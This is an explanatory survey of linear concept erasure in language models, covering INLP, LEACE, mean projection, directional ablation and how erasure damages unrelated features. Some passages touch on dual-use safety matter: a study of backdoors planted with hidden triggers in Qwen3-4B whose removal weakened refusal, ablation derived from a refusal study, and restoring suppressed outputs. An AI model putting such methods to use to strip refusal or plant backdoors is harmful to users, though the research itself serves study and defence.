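# Collateral damage from linear concept erasure in language models

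## How linear erasure works and what counts as collateral damage

Linear concept erasure removes information about a chosen concept from a neural network's internal representations, usually by projecting them onto a smaller space in which the concept no longer shows. Researchers apply it to language models to reduce gender bias, to test whether a model relies on some property of its input, or to suppress a behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. It requires labelled examples and some linear algebra, but no retraining. The removed part of a representation often carries other information as well. A model edited to stop linking "nurse" with women may also lose the information that a king is a man, and it may translate worse or write less fluent text. Collateral damage is any loss of information or function that the erasure did not target.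 Most measurements of it come from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### Representations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. A series of layers then rewrites each list, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's list. The list at a given layer is the token's representation there, and it can be treated as a point, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edited representations of 768 to 5,376 dimensions.

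Directions in that space can carry meaning. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings, a simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Each vector in the study had 300 numbers, learned from Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives a similar result. A line along which a concept varies is its concept direction, and if a concept needs several directions, they span a concept subspace.

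Researchers check whether representations carry a concept by training a linear classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, which divides the space in two with a flat boundary. Linear erasure is meant to make every such classifier useless for predicting the concept.

### Projection in two dimensions

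*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Four texts have representations of two numbers each. The two texts with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the two without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The average is (0, 1) for texts with the concept and (0, −1) for texts without it, so the concept direction is vertical.

An orthogonal projection moves every point along the vertical direction onto the horizontal axis. Two points land on (1, 0) and two on (−1, 0). Each pair contains one text with the concept and one without, so no classifier can separate them. The vertical direction, which the projection sets to zero, is its kernel, and the horizontal axis, where all the outputs lie, is its range. To remove a direction v of length one, the projection maps x to x − (x·v)v, which subtracts the part of x that lies along v.

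An oblique projection can have the same kernel but a slanted range. In this example, it moves the points vertically onto the diagonal, at (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1). This removes the concept just as completely, but reduces the average squared distance the points move from 2 to 1. The second number contained both the concept and a copy of the first number. The points move less because the oblique projection keeps that copy, while the orthogonal projection removes it along with the concept.

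### From word pairs to class averages

Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he". They took the difference within each pair and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explained most of the variation. They removed it only from gender-neutral words, leaving words such as "brother" and "queen" unchanged. An optional step then made the two words of a pair equally distant from every neutral word, but they noted a drawback. One can "grandfather a regulation" but not grandmother one, and this step erases that distinction. Exempting words is easy in a table of fixed vectors but much harder inside a language model, where a single projection typically acts on every token.

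A direction picked from a few word pairs also misses much of the concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the representations onto the directions that don't affect its prediction, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier can predict the concept. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

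Each round of INLP removes one dimension for a two-valued concept and more for a concept with more values. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to try to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, an early language model with 768-dimensional representations. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly readable, while their own method removed only 17 dimensions.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) traces the waste to INLP's choice of direction. INLP removes the direction that best predicts a concept, which is generally not the direction whose removal most damages prediction. The paper recasts erasure as a game in which one player picks a linear predictor to minimise the error, while the other picks an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions to maximise it. For classification, the game has no known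 closed-form solution, so the paper's method, R-LACE, approximates one by gradient steps. For linear regression, the exact solution is to remove the covariance between the representation and the concept, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

With a two-valued concept, that covariance points along the difference between the two class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces mean projection, an eraser that uses only this difference. It subtracts one class's average representation from the other's and projects the resulting direction away. For gender, one such projection achieved what INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to do. INLP shifted some word-similarity and bias scores further than mean projection did, but adding random projections to mean projection reproduced those shifts, so the extra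 effect probably had little to do with gender.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which can erase concepts with more than two values. SAL computes the covariance between each number in the representation and each value of the concept, finds the directions in which they vary together most, and removes those directions. For a two-valued concept, it is equivalent to mean projection.

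### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly when linear erasure succeeds. Representations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier predicts it better than a constant guess. They proved that this is equivalent to every class having the same average representation, and also to the representation having zero covariance with the concept. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output on the class's average representation. If the averages are equal, the classifier gives every class the same output on average, and under any convex loss (the usual kind, including the one for logistic regression) it cannot beat a constant guess.

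Write the edit as r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector, and write Σxz for the covariance between representation and concept. The edited covariance is then PΣxz, and guardedness requires

PΣxz = 0.

So the kernel of P must contain the directions in Σxz. The condition leaves the range free, and this freedom is what separates SAL from LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues derived by asking for the guarding edit that moves representations the least. Its formula is

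r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation and W is a whitening map, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the concept's directions in the whitened space, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula centres the representation, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original representation.

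LEACE's projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but generally oblique in the original space, because undoing the whitening tilts it. For a two-valued concept, mean projection and LEACE both move a point parallel to the line between the class averages. Mean projection moves it by its coordinate in that direction, while LEACE moves it by an amount proportional to the best linear prediction of the concept from the whole representation. In the four-point example, that prediction is the second number minus the first, which recovers the concept perfectly. Subtracting it from the second number produces the diagonal solution.

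He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser, but not automatically on new data. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, and a linear classifier may recover it within a subgroup. Erasure can also fail completely on categories absent from the fitting data. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), LEACE erased language identity using twelve languages, but a classifier still recognised six other languages with almost 100% accuracy.

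### Directional ablation

The same operation can target a behaviour. Arditi and colleagues introduced directional ablation in 2024, in a study of how models refuse requests. The method averages the model's representations over each of two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the method as then removing that direction from every token's representation at every layer while the model runs.

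This is mean projection with a direction from one layer reused at all the others. Reuse weakens the theoretical justification, because the class averages at another layer may differ along another direction, and zero covariance need not hold there. The practical reason for removing the direction at every layer is that later layers can write the component back in after a single removal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that, for this reason, took a direction from layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers of a model. Most of the derailed responses under study disappeared. Removing a random direction instead changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour persisted. Changed wording is therefore poor evidence that an ablation removed what it was meant to remove.

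Ablation also differs from steering by subtracting a fixed amount of a direction. Ablation subtracts only a representation's component along the direction, so a representation with almost no such component barely changes. Fixed subtraction shifts every representation equally, including those that carry none of the signal. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) compares the two methods for sycophancy. Stronger fixed subtraction suppressed more of the target but retained less of the rest.

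### Intended loss and collateral damage

Whether a loss counts as damage depends on the purpose of the edit. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) set the goal for a debiased model using prompts like "the king laughed because" and "the plumber laughed because". The word "king" carries factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning or stated in the text. A preference for "he" after "plumber" reflects stereotypical gender, an association the model has learned for a neutral word. A debiased model should favor neither pronoun in the plumber prompt, so a lower probability of "he" is an intended loss there, but it is collateral damage in the king prompt.

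Factual gender matters for much more than pronouns. Limisiewicz and colleagues mention the question of who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and translation into German, which has separate words for a female and a male doctor. What counts as collateral damage depends on the use. If an employer wants a CV-screening program to ignore gender entirely, factual gender is part of the target, and the collateral damage would be that the program identifies applicants' professions less accurately.

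Avitan and colleagues measure leakage and collateral damage separately. Leakage is how far above chance a new classifier still predicts the erased concept. To measure damage, they check whether classifiers can still predict control concepts, which ought to survive the edit. They acknowledge that the concepts at risk are usually unknown in advance. A good score therefore covers only the controls that researchers chose to include.

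### New classifiers and frozen models

One way to test an edit is to train a new classifier on the edited representations. Another is to run them through the frozen model, whose later layers process the changed inputs with their old weights. The two tests can give quite different results.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that if two projections share a kernel, linear classifiers newly trained on their outputs make identical predictions. The proof assumes that the classifiers are trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and that the training loss has a unique minimum. SAL at full strength and LEACE share a kernel, so under these conditions a new classifier scores the same after either one. In the four-point example, a new classifier can recover the first number equally well from (1, 0) or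 (1, 1), but a frozen layer that relied on the second number receives 0 for every text after the orthogonal projection, and 1 or −1 after the oblique one.

Newly trained classifiers can also fail to detect a change at all. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines filters that shrink certain directions without deleting them. A new classifier compensates by enlarging its weights, and its balanced accuracy averaged 0.893 both with and without the filter. This result alone does not show how the filter would affect the text a model generates.

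Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last layer and tested a profession classifier on short biographies, first frozen and then refitted. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% when frozen and recovered to 78.1% after refitting. Refitting also brought back some of the bias. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession had fallen from 0.198 to 0.084, and it rose to 0.158 after refitting. The frozen test is more relevant for a language model that has to keep producing text, because retraining the later layers usually takes too much compute. Shao and colleagues had already warned that erasure without retraining can hurt performance, with their method and with others.

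LEACE helps a frozen model by changing its representations as little as possible. The same edit minimises the average squared change however the directions are weighted, so any fixed linear readout also changes as little, on that average, as guardedness permits. Even this change can be too large for later parts of the model. In the four-point example, the second number was 2, 0, 0 and −2, and after LEACE it is 1, 1, −1 and −1. A later unit that responds only to values above 1.5 used to respond to the first text and now responds to none. The average also ignores which changes matter to a task, so Holstege and colleagues add a constraint that protects a named signal. In Belrose and colleagues' tests on language models, LEACE harmed next-token prediction, though less than SAL did.

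## Why removing one direction weakens another

Linear erasure can damage a feature unrelated to its target. A feature here is any property of the input that a network represents along some direction. Projecting out feature B's direction also removes part of feature A if the two directions overlap, which is the geometric form of entanglement. If they are at right angles, A survives intact. Correlated labels for A and B can also cause damage by tilting the erased direction towards A.

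### The cost of an orthogonal projection

Let u be the direction to keep and v the direction to erase, both of length one. Their overlap is the cosine r = u·v, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The orthogonal projection subtracts from u its part along v and leaves u − rv. The squared length of what remains is

(u − rv)·(u − rv) = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

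| Cosine r | Squared length left | Length left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The loss grows with the square of the cosine r, so small overlaps cause almost no loss, and a cosine of −0.6 causes the same loss as one of 0.6.

A newly trained classifier can compensate for a shorter u if enough of u remains to distinguish it from noise, but a frozen layer cannot. Suppose a unit in a later layer detects A by taking the dot product of the representation with u, and a text contains an amount a of feature A and an amount b of feature B. The unit receives a + rb before the edit and (1 − r²)a afterwards. The edit removes the interference from B, but it also reduces the signal for A to 64% of its original strength at r = 0.6 and to 19% at r = 0.9.

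### Keeping one direction exactly

An oblique map can remove v without weakening u, because its range doesn't have to be orthogonal to v. Such a map is a matrix P with Pu = u and Pv = 0. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) proved in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that one exists whenever |r| is below 1, but that it must lengthen some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − r²).

The proof takes a few lines. Let s be the direction of length one that lies in the same plane as u and v, at right angles to v. Then

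u = rv + √(1 − r²) s.

Applying P removes the first term, so Pu = √(1 − r²) Ps. Since Pu must equal u, Ps = u/√(1 − r²). P maps s, which has length one, to a vector of length 1/√(1 − r²).

For r = 0.6, take u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), which makes s = (0, 1). The orthogonal projection turns u into (0, 0.8). Now let P have the rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1). This matrix discards the first coordinate and puts 0.75 times the second coordinate in its place:

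- v = (1, 0) becomes (0, 0), so B is gone.
- u = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), so A is unchanged.
- s = (0, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25, or 1/0.8.

The substitution works for u because u's first coordinate is 0.75 times its second, but it is wrong for anything else that uses the second coordinate. The orthogonal projection would leave a third feature at (0, 1) unchanged, whereas P makes it a quarter longer and points it along u. Preserving A therefore shifts the damage to other features and to noise. The minimum amplification is 1.005 at r = 0.1, 2.29 at r = 0.9 and 7.09 at r = 0.99.

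The map that Samanta and colleagues use to attain the bound keeps u and discards every other direction, which would be useless in a language model. Fortunately, a much gentler map has the same amplification. Ipsen and Meyer (1995), in *The Angle Between Complementary Subspaces*, show that the largest amplification of any oblique projection is 1/sin θ, where θ is the smallest angle between its range and its kernel. They also give the amplification of projections that remove a single dimension. Their formula applies to

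Px = x − v(w·x)/(1 − r²), with w = v − ru.

This map removes v, keeps u, and leaves every vector orthogonal to both unchanged. Its amplification is again exactly 1/√(1 − r²), regardless of the space's dimension.

The oblique projection in *LEACE* does not solve this problem. Its formula does not include u, so it preserves u exactly only if the data happen to allow it.

At r = −1 no linear map works. The two directions are then u = −v, so Pu = −Pv, and if Pv is zero, Pu is zero as well. The same holds at r = 1. Samanta and colleagues also prove a version for approximate edits. If an edit moves u by at most δ, leaves at most a length ε of v, and amplifies nothing by more than K, then

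δ + |r|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − r²).

At r = −1 the limit becomes δ + ε ≥ 1 for any K, so whatever the edit takes from B it also takes from A. At less extreme values of r, an edit can remove v and still keep part of u. At r = 0.6, a map that removes v completely and amplifies nothing (K = 1) has to move u by at least 0.2. The matrix with rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) reaches this minimum by mapping u to (0.48, 0.64), which has the same direction as u and 80% of its length. The orthogonal projection moves u by 0.6. Partial-strength erasure, which leaves some of v in place, relaxes the limit further.

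### Superposition

Directions may overlap because a network has run out of room. Superposition is the packing of more features into a representation than it has dimensions. In a space of m dimensions at most m directions can all be at right angles, so extra features have to share. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on the sharing: among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine of size

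√((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

or more. For 16 features in 4 dimensions this is 0.45. Erasing one feature of that pair by orthogonal projection costs the other at least 20% of its squared length.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied when networks pack features this way. It trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. The output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them at overlapping angles. Overlap causes interference, where an active feature produces false readings in the outputs for its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, so interference adds less error than storing the extra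 features removes.

Two features, A and B, can share one dimension without interfering if they point in opposite directions and are not active together. When only A is active, it produces a negative value on B's output, which the ReLU sets to zero. When both are active, their contributions partly cancel, so A at strength 0.3 produces the same activation as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3.

The damage from an erasure depends heavily on how the features are arranged. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the features formed a regular pentagon. According to the cosine formula, erasing one of them would leave its two neighbours, at 72 degrees, with 90% of their squared length, but the two features on the far side, at 144 degrees, with only 35%. In a network that stores four features as two opposite pairs, erasing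 one feature would also erase the opposite one and leave the other pair untouched.

How often features occur together affects how their directions are arranged. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if not.

Real text may produce more overlap than this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together formed clusters because their overlap helps the network reconstruct its input. For example, an active "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The clusters were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but they returned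 at 800 when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Related features can therefore share directions because sharing is efficient, not only because the network is crowded, and an eraser aimed at one feature is most likely to damage the related features that overlap with it.

### Two features on one line

Samanta and colleagues tested the case r = −1 in a network small enough to trace every feature. Its input has 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, at a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses the input into four numbers, and a decoder with a ReLU reconstructs all 16. In 30 models, they forced A and B into exactly opposite directions and held the encoder fixed during training. They compared several ways of removing B on the same test inputs.

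| Edit | Detection of B | Error on A | Mean error on the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Train the decoder to keep B's output low | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

The errors are mean squared errors. Detection is the probability that B's output is higher for an input with B than for one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

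Both erasers reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. An output stuck at zero would have an expected error of about 0.041 on such inputs, so A's output was useless after either erasure. LEACE did hardly better than the plain projection because its advantage comes from its choice of range, which makes no difference to A, whose direction lies entirely in the kernel. A accounts for only about a third of the error that the plain projection added across the 15 remaining features. The rest was spread over the other 14, whose errors each rose much less, as one would expect with 16 features in four dimensions.

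The researchers imposed this geometry, so to test whether training produces it unaided, they trained the encoder as well in 1,200 separate runs. They counted how often A and B ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9. The runs varied the rarity of the features, the number of dimensions, and how often a "gate" removed either A or B from inputs containing both. Opposite directions emerged in 13 of 240 runs without the gate, 61 when it acted a quarter of the time, and 116 when it always acted, so that A and B never occurred together. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues found for features that exclude each other, but the gate also makes A and B rarer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exclusion. Training therefore often produces opposite pairs under some conditions, but about half the runs did not produce them even in the most favourable setting.

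### Suppressing the output instead

The last two rows of the table show edits that left A unchanged. Each output of the decoder has its own weights, so with the encoder fixed, training B's output to stay low does not affect any other output. However, B stays in the representation. After this training, a linear classifier fitted to the four hidden numbers still detected B with a score of 0.867, so the training did not remove B by the standard of linear guardedness.

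Samanta and colleagues could partly restore B's output by changing only its bias, the constant the decoder adds before the ReLU. Suppression had left B's value below zero on almost every input, so the ReLU set it to zero. In 100 models with opposite directions, restoring the bias saved before suppression raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. An attacker would need the saved bias to use this exact procedure, but the result shows that an output of zero is poor evidence of erasure.

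Recovery also depends on the network's architecture. With a second trainable layer, restoring the bias raised detection only to 0.538. With GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, the suppressed output became very small but still ranked inputs almost as well as before (0.851).

When training could also change the encoder, the length of B's encoder direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear classifier on the hidden numbers scored 0.511, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees reached 0.722, so some information survived. The mean error on the other 15 features fell to 0.0152. Much of that improvement came from letting the encoder train, since the error also fell to 0.0165 in runs without suppression.

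In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, with no instruction about B, and the length of B's direction still fell to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in every training input, the length stayed at 0.2. The direction had shrunk because B added noise to the other outputs, and training removed that noise. Retraining can therefore remove most of an unwanted feature and free the dimension it shared, whereas a projection applied to a frozen model cannot change the directions the model has learned.

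### Overlap in language models

Researchers can use a toy model to show that a kind of damage is possible and to identify its cause, because they choose the features and know where each one lies. The cosine formula and the amplification bound follow from algebra and hold at any width, but how much a real model's features overlap has to be measured. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for real models, or for features whose meanings depend on each other.

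Language models appear to use superposition. Liu and colleagues examined the matrix that converts the last representation into a score for each token, in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The matrix contains a vector for each token. Although there are tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, every token had a nonzero vector. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as their theory predicts.

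This makes crowding much less dangerous than the toy network suggests. An overlap of 1/√m is 0.5 in four dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096, where erasing one feature removes about 0.02% of another's squared length. Random directions overlap about as much, with cosines that have a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 in spaces of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, according to *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). If 50,000 features were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the total loss from erasing one would equal the squared length of about 11 other features, but no single feature would lose much. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, however, rare features had larger overlaps than frequent ones, so assuming an even spread may understate the harm to rare knowledge.

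Those random cosines also provide a baseline for interpreting measured ones. A cosine of 0.05 in spaces of that size is about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but erasing one direction by orthogonal projection would remove only 0.25% of the other's squared length. The formula gives the amount of signal lost, but the harm depends on whether later layers were using that signal, so a large cosine does not guarantee a change in behaviour. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the same paper reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between steering directions fitted to different datasets, though steering along them had no effect on the behaviour under study.

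Some directions overlap enough that removing one weakens another. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and activates with a hidden trigger. In a backdoored version of Qwen3-4B, the backdoor direction overlapped substantially with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing only the backdoor direction made the model give harmful responses more often. Most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction, so comparing the backdoor direction with that one alone would have understated the risk.

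Kim and colleagues therefore edit the model's weights so that the reading along the backdoor direction becomes zero while the readings along four refusal directions stay the same. The edit at each layer is oblique, and the formula above gives its amplification, where r is now the length of the backdoor direction's projection onto the whole refusal subspace. Adding directions to that subspace cannot reduce r, so protecting another direction either increases the amplification or leaves it unchanged.

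## How correlated training data puts useful features into the erased subspace

Damage can also come from the data used to fit the eraser, even if the model represents two concepts in separate directions. If most of the nurses in the labelled examples are women, information about nursing helps to predict gender, so the fitted gender direction includes some of it. Projecting out that direction then removes some of the profession information too.

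Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analysed this problem for INLP, then a standard linear eraser, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their measurements are now mostly of historical interest because newer erasers remove far fewer dimensions. But the problem remains, and in 2026 Avitan and colleagues still named correlation between concepts as the reason that erasing one risks damaging others.

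### Why a concept classifier uses task features

Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to predict a concept, such as gender, can give weight to task features, such as profession, even under conditions that should make erasure easy. In their setup, the representation splits cleanly into task features and concept features. The concept features alone predict the concept perfectly, so the classifier gains no accuracy by using the task features.

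The training objective can lead a concept classifier to use task features. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough. Suppose a classifier uses only the concept features, and the task features also separate the two concept values among the examples closest to its boundary, called margin points. Tilting the classifier slightly towards the task features then moves the boundary further from all of these points.

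For example, let the first coordinate be profession and the second gender, with margin points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A classifier that reads only gender has a margin of 1. If it tilts by 10 degrees, the margin becomes

cos 10° + sin 10° ≈ 0.985 + 0.174 ≈ 1.16.

The tilt loses 1.5% of the gender reading and gains more than ten times as much from profession. As the angle shrinks, the loss falls with the square of the angle and the gain only in proportion to it, so a small enough tilt always gains more than it loses. Examples further from the boundary can lose a little margin without becoming the closest ones. The classifier that uses gender alone therefore never has the widest margin.

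### From a tilted classifier to a damaged representation

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a fair classifier that predicts profession from the first coordinate and ignores gender. Suppose INLP's gender classifier learns the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8), and two people with the same profession are at (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out this direction moves the first person to (−0.32, 0.24) and the second to (1.6, −1.2). The frozen profession classifier now assigns them different professions only because of their gender.

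Their theorem shows that the first projection mixes concept and task features if the concept classifier gives weight to both, as in this example. If the classifier gives weight only to task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched, though the paper calls this case very unlikely. Later rounds cannot repair either kind of damage, because a projection sends every point on a line to the same place, even though those points had different task features. Each further round shrinks the representation, provided that the new classifier's direction is not a combination of earlier ones, so enough rounds can remove everything, and in two dimensions this takes only two.

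The theorem assumes a fixed representation centred on zero, a clean split between task and concept features, concept features that predict perfectly, and maximum-margin training. The clean split and the perfect prediction both make erasure easier, so relaxing them is unlikely to prevent the failure. The assumption about margin points matters much more and is easy to violate. In the example above, one more training point at (−1, 1) would make every tilt reduce the margin. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the concept has only one feature, the classifier uses task features exactly when the margin-point condition holds. The lemma therefore depends on which examples lie near the boundary, which the overall correlation indicates only roughly. Real concept classifiers are also trained briefly and with a different loss, so experiments are needed to show whether the failure occurs in practice.

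### Erasing a concept that the classifier did not use

Kumar and colleagues first trained classifiers on data in which the concept didn't help predict the task label. For example, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between two sentences using only pairs without negation words. They then froze each classifier and fitted INLP to data in which the task label and the concept label agreed in a chosen share of examples, κ. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the labels always agree. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for the three real datasets, which had 10,000 examples each, and sums of word embeddings for the synthetic one.

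Erasing an unused concept should leave accuracy unchanged. After about 20 rounds, the frozen classifiers performed as follows:

| Task | Erased concept | Accuracy when κ was above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict the other? | Negation words | About 50%, no better than guessing |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from wording and location | Below 60% |
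| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Does a synthetic text contain number words? | Text length | About 50% |

Accuracy fell faster at higher κ. At κ = 0.5, the classifiers on real data did not collapse, but the one on synthetic data eventually did. Running INLP for too long can therefore be harmful even without correlation.

Conditions in the real-data test were harsher than those the lemma assumes. At κ = 0.5, a new classifier predicted the concept from the original representations with only about 50% accuracy, which suggests that they did not encode it linearly. At higher κ, INLP could find little except task features. Still, the representations did not shrink to zero, which the paper attributes to features unrelated to the concept label.

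Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic texts with κ = 0.8, changing a text's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the round where accuracy first dropped, although the original classifier had ignored length. Retraining the final layer after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

### The consequence for amnesic probing

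In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to find out which properties a model relies on. They erased a property from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. If accuracy fell further than it did after removing the same number of random directions, they concluded that BERT had used the property. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing random directions cut it to 56.5%. Erasing phrase boundaries had almost no effect, although a linear classifier could identify them with well above chance accuracy.

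Kumar and colleagues object to the amnesic test because erasure also lowered the accuracy of their own classifiers, which had ignored the concept. The test would have wrongly indicated that these classifiers used it. Removing the same number of random directions is a poor control for this error, because random directions are much less likely than a fitted concept direction to line up with task features correlated with the concept.

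Elazar and colleagues anticipated that INLP might remove correlated properties. As a second control, they gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the fine-grained tags but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role, so INLP had evidently removed something else too. Even full recovery would not prove that the erasure was clean, because the retrained layer can use the supplied labels to compensate for other losses. With coarse part-of-speech tags, accuracy reached 97.3%, higher than before the erasure.

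*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with newer erasers. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent, and the figures in brackets are for erasing the same number of random directions. Unedited BERT scored 94.1%.

| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
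| Dependency labels | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

INLP needed 240 to 779 projections, while mean projection and LEACE needed only 12 to 45. For dependency labels and fine tags, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE always did more damage than removing random directions. But erasing dependency labels reduced accuracy by 85 points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE, which suggests that most of the original effect came from removing so many dimensions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs on BERT and did not vary how strongly the erased property correlates with others, so their results don't resolve the objection about correlated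 features.

### LEACE and mean projection

The lemma does not apply to LEACE or mean projection, since neither trains a classifier. Correlation affects the directions they erase even more easily, because no condition on margin points is needed. Suppose that the first coordinate of a representation is the task label and the second is the concept label, that each is 1 or −1 equally often, and that they agree in 90% of texts. The average representation is (0.8, 1) when the concept label is 1 and (−0.8, −1) when it is −1. Both methods therefore remove the direction (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1). Any task feature whose average differs between the concept classes becomes part of the erased direction.

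In this example, LEACE replaces the task coordinate with

task − 0.8 × concept

and sets the concept coordinate to zero. In the 90% of texts where the labels agree, the task signal shrinks from 1 to 0.2. In the other 10% it grows to 1.8. A little noise is then enough to cause errors on the commonest kind of text. More data would not help, because linear guardedness requires equal class averages and the task feature's averages really do differ. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes the general point that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible when the wanted information itself reveals the concept.

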